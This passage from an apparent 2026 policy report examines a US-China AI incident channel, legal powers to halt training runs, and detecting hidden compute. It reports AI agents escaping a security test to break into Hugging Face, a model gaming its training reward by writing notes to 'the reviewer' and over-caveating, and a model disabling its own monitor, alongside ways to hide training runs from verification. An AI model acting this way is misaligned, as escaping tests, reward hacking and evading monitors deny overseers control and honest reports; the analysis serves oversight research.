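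ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two AI passages, which are nearly identical. In both, the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" in a new dialogue, and they agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both also refer to the "next exchange," which suggests the governments count the September talks as the first.

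The most visible difference is the name, which is "AI" throughout the Chinese text. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents," and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. The difference may not matter, because the White House uses SI as another name for AI in general. But in a dispute, an American official could argue that a channel for SI incidents covers only the most advanced systems, a limit that nothing in the Chinese text supports.

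The next exchange was to happen "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. A Treasury spokesperson had told Reuters earlier in September that the two sides might meet in October, which the American wording allowed.

The Chinese text also records a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes this as speeding up work already under way. If an AI system controlling a weapon malfunctioned, an official might first have to decide which of the two channels to use.

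### The Shenzhen meeting and the missing session

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. China's public summary listed none of this work, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

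As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date for the session due that month. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may count that meeting as the session. It is unclear whether officials held a separate one.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI. When asked what "minimum" meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*).

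The most likely candidate is an understanding that Bessent described the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent gives two versions of it in one sentence: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." An AI system that chose a single minor target by itself would break the first version but possibly not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of November 28, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other military action, but it does not cover how companies train models.

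Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the public texts leave open

Neither government has defined an incident, as Stan and Berkowitz (2026) both noted in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The original American proposal covered threats to national security. Bessent later described an arrangement in which each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. That would exclude Ruhl's hypothetical case, in which China learns that a system trained by a laboratory in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. It might also exclude a worrying laboratory test result, because nothing has happened yet outside the laboratory, even though a prepared halt would depend on such results being reported.

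The public texts do not name an office on either side to send or receive an alert. They set no deadline for acknowledging or answering one, and they do not specify what the receiver should do afterward.

Officials may have settled some of these points in private. Governments often keep the working details of crisis lines secret, and the idea for the channel had been on paper for only two months by the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Still, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both shared criteria for when an incident calls for notice and a common understanding of how to respond. EconoTimes quotes LaRoche's worry that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack, a danger Xiao also described.

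Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who spoke to Chen before the September talks, expected limited results but thought a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. That seems right, since joint monitoring would already be more than either government has promised.

### Designs for the channel

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published provisional recommendations for an incident channel after the Beijing summit. They found that existing lines between Washington and Beijing fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

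The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries could be too slow for an alert, because setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice. In July, OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in a day after finding the evidence. If Washington had asked for a call as soon as OpenAI had that evidence, Beijing could have read the news a day before the two sides spoke.

Expertise matters because the person who answers has to judge how serious the event is. A military duty officer may not know whether a model switching off its own monitor is alarming. Protocols are shared definitions and procedures both sides can rely on, and none exist for AI. Elmgren and Koh use "resilience" to mean that the channel should keep working when relations are bad, which the existing lines have repeatedly failed to do.

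One proposal is a small, bilateral channel for sharing technical facts about incidents. Civilian agencies would run it and use it regularly for routine messages, so that their staff know each other before an emergency. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors, and leave hostile acts by states to other mechanisms.

Elmgren and Koh do not want the channel used for attributing attacks, but this rule would be hard to apply. At the start of an incident, nobody may know whether a state is behind it, and the receiving government will want to know that first. A message that an event was an accident is already a claim about who was responsible, and that claim may be the most valuable part of the alert for the receiver.

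Their definition of an incident would also exclude much of what a prepared halt would need to cover. It is limited to a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an "urgent large-scale response." The July break-in endangered property, but Hugging Face contained it without a large-scale response. A test that revealed a dangerous ability in an unfinished model would fit the definition even less. To support a halt, the definition would need a second category for findings that have not yet hurt anyone.

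Elmgren and Koh keep the channel voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, because they expect this to make agreement easier. In September the governments agreed to a channel without attaching any duty to it, which suggests Elmgren and Koh were right. Americans worry that China would demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to fear the same things. They see signs of such shared fear in Washington's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model and in China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan, which put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

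A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, calls for a standing body that would meet regularly, rather than an emergency line. The body would develop shared definitions of risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterward. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups with technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two countries would phase in the body.

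The two proposals fit together because a standing body would have time to write the definitions that a duty officer must apply at short notice. It could also study false alarms. If officials from both countries reviewed one together and agreed on why it had looked convincing, they might trust the next warning more. Neither proposal contains an instruction to stop anything, though Elmgren and Koh want their channel to remain open to "deeper coordination" later.

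### Who would be on the line

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department handle alerts on the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with frontier developers. The State Department already hosts the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which sends and receives arms control notices. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could handle alerts together with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, which also oversees security assessments of models before release.

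Under this plan, an alert about an American model would go from the company to CAISI, then to the State Department, China's foreign ministry, the CAC and finally the Chinese developers. Each of these five transfers could delay the alert or let someone soften its wording. Elmgren and Koh would shorten the path by routing messages to technical staff without first sending them up the political chain. That would help people understand an incident, but technical staff cannot order a halt, so the message would also have to reach someone who can.

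This is the gap between expertise and authority that Xiao wrote about, and Asia Society documents it office by office. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but developers take part voluntarily and CAISI cannot block a release. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days after he started. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Bessent has influence with the president and runs the talks with China, but he has only a small staff and his department has little experience with AI.

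Authority over AI is no clearer in China. Several ministries, the security services and the military have a stake in it, and Asia Society finds no body with clear power to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest on paper. Asia Society expects that without institutions that have this power, an endorsement from the two presidents will produce "a channel, not a process," which fairly describes the situation after September.

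The line also depends on what companies notice and disclose, and Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They would still build the line now, because waiting for good reporting could take too long. The July case only partly supports them, since even a perfect line to Beijing would have carried nothing useful before OpenAI's monitor raised its alert on July 19.

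### What one alert would have to contain

Elmgren and Koh want a standard template and suggest drawing on existing schemes such as the Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Neither government has published such a template. The table shows a hypothetical message that Washington could have sent on July 21, 2026, about the Hugging Face break-in.

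| Part of the message | What it might have contained |
| --- | --- |
| Sender | Name and office of the duty officer, time of sending, and a code that proves the message is genuine |
| Event | AI agents in an OpenAI security test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face |
| Intent | This was an accident. No American agency ordered it |
| Present state | The attack is over, and OpenAI has deactivated the unreleased model involved |
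| Certainty | OpenAI found the evidence in its own records on July 20. No outside investigator has checked it |
| Signs to look for | Traces that the agents left, which Chinese companies can search for in their own systems |
| Request | Please check for related break-ins. We are not asking you to stop any training |
| Next contact | A named technical expert, available now, and a written update within 24 hours |

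The line about intent matters most to the receiver and is the hardest to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack would write the same thing. Beijing can check for the listed signs itself, but sharing them is risky because the traces that help a defender find an intruder can also show an attacker how the intruder got in. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. That may work for routine messages, but a warning without sensitive details may be too vague to act on.

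An alert that starts a halt would need a different request. It would state which of the agreement's triggers the evidence meets, list the work the sender has already stopped, and ask the receiver to stop the same kinds of work by a stated time. A finding from a laboratory test would leave no traces in anyone's network, so the sender could instead describe a test for Chinese developers to run on their own models, provided the description did not also teach them how to build the dangerous ability.

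The reply also needs rules. It would help to separate acknowledging an alert from answering it, because an official who fears that "received" will sound like "agreed" may not respond at all. For example, an acknowledgment might be due within an hour, technical questions within a day and a decision on the halt within three days. These times are illustrative, but they are in the right range for stopping a run that still has weeks to go. They would be far too slow for an AI system already spreading through networks.

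### The Soviet precedent

Journalists have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly diplomatic messages traveled. Ruhl quotes a recollection by Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who had depended on a telegraph messenger and could only pray that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl.

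The Washington-Moscow hotline was a teletype that carried written messages, and operators tested it every hour. Leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. As Ruhl admits, it is hard to know how much the hotline helped, because most such messages are secret and nobody can rerun the crises without it.

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 added a duty to report, which the hotline agreement lacked. Each country had to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, and the weapon's owner had to do everything possible to make it harmless. This is a closer precedent for a prepared halt than the hotline, because it required action as well as an alert. But only the weapon's owner had to act, whereas under a prepared halt the side receiving the warning would also have to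 stop work on systems it may believe are safe.

Ruhl proposed an AI Incidents Measures Agreement on this model in 2024. The 1971 agreement also required warnings of certain planned missile launches, and Ruhl would add a similar notice for major AI training runs. With such notices, an alert could refer to a run that Beijing already knew about. Without them, Beijing might first learn of the run from the alert, and its officials would wonder what else Washington had not mentioned.

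### The unanswered calls

Washington and Beijing have had a hotline since 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link since 2008, so equipment has not been the main problem. China did not answer American calls on the hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island in 2001. According to Elmgren and Koh, China also left the defense link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

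The Belgrade case is the most troubling for an AI channel. The United States had done the damage, said it was an accident, and wanted to explain. Washington would be in the same position if an American AI system broke into a Chinese power company. In 2023 the balloon was China's and China was the one that needed to explain, but the line still did not work.

The defense link has worked at least once. In 2020, after American officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise attack, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. No public quarrel had started, so Beijing had nothing to lose by answering. A warning about a model still in training might arrive in similar conditions, before anyone has been hurt or embarrassed. That is a reason to send alerts early, and perhaps the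 best argument that an AI channel could work better than the older lines.

Godek and Elmgren base their model on a lower-profile mechanism, the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that talks can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The consultations have lasted more than two decades, with interruptions. They did not prevent the Hainan collision, and China canceled them in August 2022 in retaliation for Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed in 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restart military talks.

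A gap of that length would disable an alert channel, though a committee that writes definitions could tolerate it. A crisis over Taiwan is also a likely time for both countries to be pushing their AI systems hardest.

Elmgren and Koh hope that civilian agencies would be less exposed to such quarrels than military ones. August 2022 gives this limited support, because China also suspended talks on climate change and drug enforcement that week. The evidence from 2026 is slightly better. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips on November 16, and three days later Xi still met Trump and discussed AI. But China had a summit to host that week, and nobody has yet tested the incident channel in a real dispute.

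An agreement on halting would have to specify what the sender of an alert should do if the other side does not reply. A written message has an advantage over a telephone call because it arrives even if nobody answers, but the sender's next step is harder to settle. If American companies are released from the halt when Beijing does not reply, Beijing can end the halt by ignoring the message. If they remain bound, they may have to stand idle while Chinese companies continue, and it is difficult to imagine an American president signing an agreement with that term.

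## Who could order a halt, and what would be switched off

If Beijing answers the alert and both governments agree to halt, officials need the legal power to stop the companies and an order specifying exactly which work engineers must stop. Neither government is known to have ordered a company to stop a training run. The nearest precedents are from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training and the US government forced two finished models off the market within hours.

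### Stopping a run

During a training run, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. A checkpoint contains the model's weights, a record of recent adjustments to them, and the run's position in the training data. To stop a run, engineers save one last checkpoint and end the program. To resume, they load that checkpoint onto the chips, which should take hours at most if the chips are still available.

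A checkpoint also lets a developer undo recent training. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training, and changed the practice tasks before continuing. Going back works only if somebody notices the fault and can tell when it began.

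Stopping a large run leaves tens of thousands of chips idle. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, so their owner will want to use them for something else, such as serving customers. If an agreement allowed that, the company could switch the chips back to the forbidden run within hours, and inspectors would find the switch harder to notice. Requiring the chips to stay idle would make compliance easier to check, but it would also make the halt much more expensive.

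The checkpoint needs protection too. For a model with a trillion weights, it would take up about 14 terabytes, which fits on a single server, and anyone who copied it could continue the run on chips in another country. Encryption and strict limits on access reduce that risk. OpenAI tightened both for its Astra model in August, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Deleting the checkpoint would be safer, but researchers would lose the evidence they need to find out what went wrong.

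### Why stopping training may not be enough

OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so an order that covered only training would have left them running. The company responded first by stopping inference. In its research clusters, it paused every run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

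Post-training also blurs the line between training and use. During reinforcement learning the model often works with real tools, so a dangerous model can do harm while it is still being trained. OpenAI had considered these runs and its internal use of models its riskiest work, because both could give a capable model access to sensitive systems.

Internal deployment would matter most in a halt meant to prevent recursive self-improvement. A company that stopped its big training run for three months but let its best finished model keep writing code and running experiments could develop better training methods during the halt, then quickly make up the lost time.

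A ban on all internal use would be too broad, because the same models help with the repairs. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defense against other models. When it moved its research to more secure systems in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. A halt could make a similar exception, but companies would be tempted to use it for other work. For example, OpenAI counts improving reward models, the software that scores a model's behavior during training, as alignment research, but better reward models may well make a model more capable too.

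To settle these questions in advance, a halt order would have to name:

- the companies, including their subsidiaries and the cloud providers that rent chips to them;
- the models, which could mean the faulty one, all those that share its training method, or all those above a compute threshold;
- the activities, from pre-training and reinforcement learning to tests with real tools, internal use for AI research, and public service;
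- the chips, including any abroad, and what they may do in the meantime;
- the checkpoints, and who may open them;
- the exceptions, such as work to diagnose the fault;
- the deadline, and who at each company must confirm that the work has stopped.

### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer most of these questions for themselves after the July incidents. Each published an account of what it had paused, OpenAI on August 18 and Anthropic on August 31.

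| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and use | Paused frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use internet tools | Paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own |
| Training | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models, for several weeks |
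| Condition for restart | Each job had to meet new security requirements | A new monitor had to be running on the tasks, and some tasks needed a manual review |
| Still on hold at publication | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many jobs involving Astra | Some high-risk tasks |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products. By September both had largely restarted the paused training, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026). The pauses show that a company in a commercial race can stop part of its training for weeks and start again. They are weaker evidence about a full stop, which would cost far more.

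Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves what to pause. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). No outside body set the conditions for restarting or checked whether the companies had met them. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before it began its largest run, but did not announce how much would be enough.

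OpenAI and Anthropic had also loosened earlier promises. On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, at which it had promised to pause development. It paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules, and some training continued. It then began rewriting the policy, according to Axios. Anthropic had once promised to stop training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February.

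Anthropic's partial pause also went unnoticed outside the company. It was probably already under way on August 14, when Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and the public learned of it more than two weeks later. If a pause at a well-known American company can stay private that long, a foreign government could just as easily miss a secret restart.

The most useful precedent for a prepared halt may be a rule OpenAI adopted afterward. When its monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Work therefore stops by default when the evidence is unclear, a case the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not settle. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Extending the rule to two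 countries would be much harder, because a false alarm would stop work at many companies instead of one job.

Anthropic's experience suggests that people can undermine a rule like this. In April, months before the public incidents, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using and readmitted those only after they were repaired. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks had stayed in training too long.

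*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Only governments could impose such pacing on companies in both countries, and both governments probably lack the legal power to do so.

### American powers

Almost everything the US government did in 2026 concerned the release of models. Power over release lets a government keep customers from using a model, but the government needs power over training to stop a company from making the model or using it internally.

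President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), gives no one the power to stop a training run. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of hacking ability. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing for the development or release of AI models, but that clause does not stop the president from using some other law. The framework could still provide early warning, because developers can ask for an assessment of a model that is still under development.

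The Center for American Progress argues that the framework has become a "secret, de facto licensing system." Such a system would apply to the release of models, since the think tank's examples are the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June and OpenAI's agreement to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

The Anthropic case shows how fast the government can act. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5's release. Commerce revoked the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government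 adopted export control directive*, but Brookings reported in mid-July that Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American users.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed this, saying the method had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Lieu (2026) complained in *AI is already too powerful* that Washington had improvised with a trade law and had no defined thresholds or intermediate steps.

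The legal basis was also weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company without public comment. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulation that Commerce cited covers military intelligence users from a few countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners. Commerce has also traditionally treated technology as exported when someone hands over something such as source code, but Fable's users see only its answers.

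Export law fits a training run even less well. If American staff train a model in an American data center, nothing leaves the country and no foreigner receives anything. The government could come closest to halting a run by restricting a company's foreign employees, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the clearest case of such technology. A control on weights could therefore lock out staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. That would slow many runs without stopping them, and Rozenshtein warns that it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

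The Defense Production Act of 1950 might give the president more authority to order a halt. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that it lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. A president might argue that it also covers rationing data center capacity, and allocate none to a dangerous run.

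Nobody has tested that argument. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts are skeptical when the government claims vast authority from vague wording. President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs relied on the act's power to gather information, which does not let the government stop a run. Most of the act's powers, including allocation, were due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

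In practice the president might not need a strong legal case. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours while disputing the reasons for it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed coordinated pacing. If the White House asked them to stop for two weeks, they would probably agree. A longer halt would be less likely to hold, because a company that suspected its Chinese rivals were still training could go to court, where a judge can sometimes suspend an order within days.

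The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives proposed by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would create a clearer power to order a shutdown. It would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use it after a serious incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied, which the department would verify through an audit or inspection. The company could appeal to the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

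The bill would still be a poor basis for a prepared halt. It covers stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting a system down, but it does not mention training. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, so a model still in training would probably fall outside it unless the Secretary widened the definitions. The Secretary could act only after an incident, and incidents during structured testing do not count. That might exclude the Hugging Face attack, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, though lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped.

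The bill would let the Secretary give orders only to the company involved in the incident, which is its most serious limitation for an agreement with China. If a Chinese model triggered the halt, the Secretary could not use the bill to stop any American training runs. The United States would need a separate law to keep its side of the agreement.

### Chinese powers

China already requires much of what the American framework leaves voluntary. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of mandatory registration and testing that regulators built up over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. The early rules dealt with how AI creates and spreads information online. According to Asia Society, generative AI services get clearance mainly by filing and registering with the lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

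These rules also mainly govern release. A company training a model that it does not yet offer to anyone may have nothing to register. The CAC could threaten to refuse clearance later, which would worry a company that needs customers, but the training run could continue in the meantime.

Other Chinese bodies control things a training run needs. The National Development and Reform Commission plans data centers and other computing infrastructure. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Public Security enforces network security. Any of them might be able to interfere with a run, but Asia Society does not identify a clear power to stop one in any of their mandates. The military has its own channel for AI, so an order from a civilian regulator might not cover its projects.

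China's technical bodies have even less authority. Its national cybersecurity standards committee helped issue the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, which covers loss of control and grades risks by severity. Officials could use those grades to help define a trigger for a halt, but the framework is not an order to halt anything. The China AI Safety and Development Association, sometimes treated as the counterpart of CAISI, is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself.

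The Communist Party's leaders could probably stop a run at any Chinese company, regardless of the regulations. Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and Asia Society expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach the leaders quickly. An order from them might take effect faster than an American one, with little risk of a lawsuit. The foreign ministry, which Elmgren and Koh suggested for handling alerts, lacks the rank to direct the CAC or the planning commission, so it would have to pass a request upward and wait. American officials might also receive only an assurance that an order existed, without ever seeing it published.

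A Chinese order would also need to cover publication. Chinese companies release the weights of almost all their models, according to Brookings, and users can then modify them without the developer's knowledge. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the weights had never left its control. If a Chinese company stopped a run but published the last checkpoint, anyone with enough chips could continue training it.

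## Detecting large training runs from outside

Once both governments have ordered a stop, each will want to know whether the other side's companies obeyed. Each can learn some of this without the other's permission, through what arms control specialists call national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists five that could apply to AI: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. All five rely on traces left by equipment and people, so they work best on projects that need a lot of both.

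### Chips, compute and electricity

Four numbers determine the compute that goes into a training run:

compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that goes into useful training calculations. (Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another.) For 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is

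100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about three times the reporting threshold in Biden's revoked executive order. The run would pass that threshold on its 29th day.

The speed in the example is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, which researchers also use as a unit. A site with 10,000 "H100-equivalents" has the computing power of 10,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the rated power of Nvidia's servers to estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts (MW). *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that servers in training use about 80% of their rated power and that cooling adds another 60%. With those assumptions, the total is 1.6 kilowatts (kW) per chip and 160 MW for 100,000 chips, about as much as 130,000 American homes use.

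The B200, a newer Nvidia chip in use in 2026, does the work of about two and a quarter H100s. On Parshall's assumptions, the same 90 days look like this:

| Chips | Compute in 90 days | Power, with cooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 160 MW |
| 100,000 B200s | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 230 MW |
| 45,000 B200s | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 MW |

An outside observer can estimate the number of chips from the building and its power supply, but has to guess at the rest. For example, an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who switched could double a run's compute to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a building that looks the same. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* distinguishes total compute, in FLOP, from a cluster's speed, in FLOP per second. From outside, a government can mostly estimate the speed. It cannot easily tell whether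 the chips spent 90 days on one large run or on ten small ones.

### Counting chips

Before searching for hidden buildings, a government can work out how many chips could be hidden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would cap training compute. It describes chips as practical to track because they are expensive and specialized, and because frontier training takes thousands of them.

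A government can start by working out roughly how many AI chips exist, using a few companies' production records or good estimates of their output. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips.

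Sales records then connect the chips to owners. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%, though it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier search that found more than 500 systems, with an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Intelligence agencies can presumably locate a larger share.

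The final step is to subtract the chips at declared sites from the total. The remainder includes any hidden chips, along with broken chips, chips in warehouses and counting errors. A 5% error on 20.2 million chips is about a million chips, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think detection could be fairly simple. Chip producers would hand over their production and sales records, auditors would compare these with the declared compute, and satellite images and electricity data would serve as an extra precaution. They are probably right about detecting whether a rival has diverted most of its chips to secret sites, but the published numbers are not nearly good enough to rule out a single secret site.

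The count is least certain for China:

- A smuggled chip appears in the records as a sale to some other country, so the world total is correct and the location is wrong.
- A Chinese company can rent chips in a third country. The records may then show the right owner and the right building, but not who is using the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could also split a run among several cloud providers to stay below reporting limits, much as money launderers split up bank deposits.
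- Chips that Chinese companies make at home never enter Nvidia's books. Washington has to estimate them from factory capacity and the share of chips that work. If it put the total at one million and were off by 30%, the error alone would be 300,000 chips.

Legal chip imports add to the count but leave records. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes the Trump administration's December 2025 plan to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The think tank IFP has urged the Commerce Department's export bureau to track where American chips are sold, and wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally.

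Beijing has different gaps in its knowledge. It can find out what Chinese factories produce but cannot demand Nvidia's sales records. It can, however, easily find large American sites through permits, company filings and press coverage.

### Satellite images and electricity records

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so observers usually identify the building by its cooling equipment. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from land use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite or aerial pictures of cooling equipment. Paperwork can be misleading, as when xAI powered a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, partly from turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where it may have been able to get permits faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data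 Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on such documents.

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these signs fade as a site gets smaller. They count about 1 kW per chip, less than Parshall's figure, which includes cooling.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a building of about 2,000 square meters, which is unusual |
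| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
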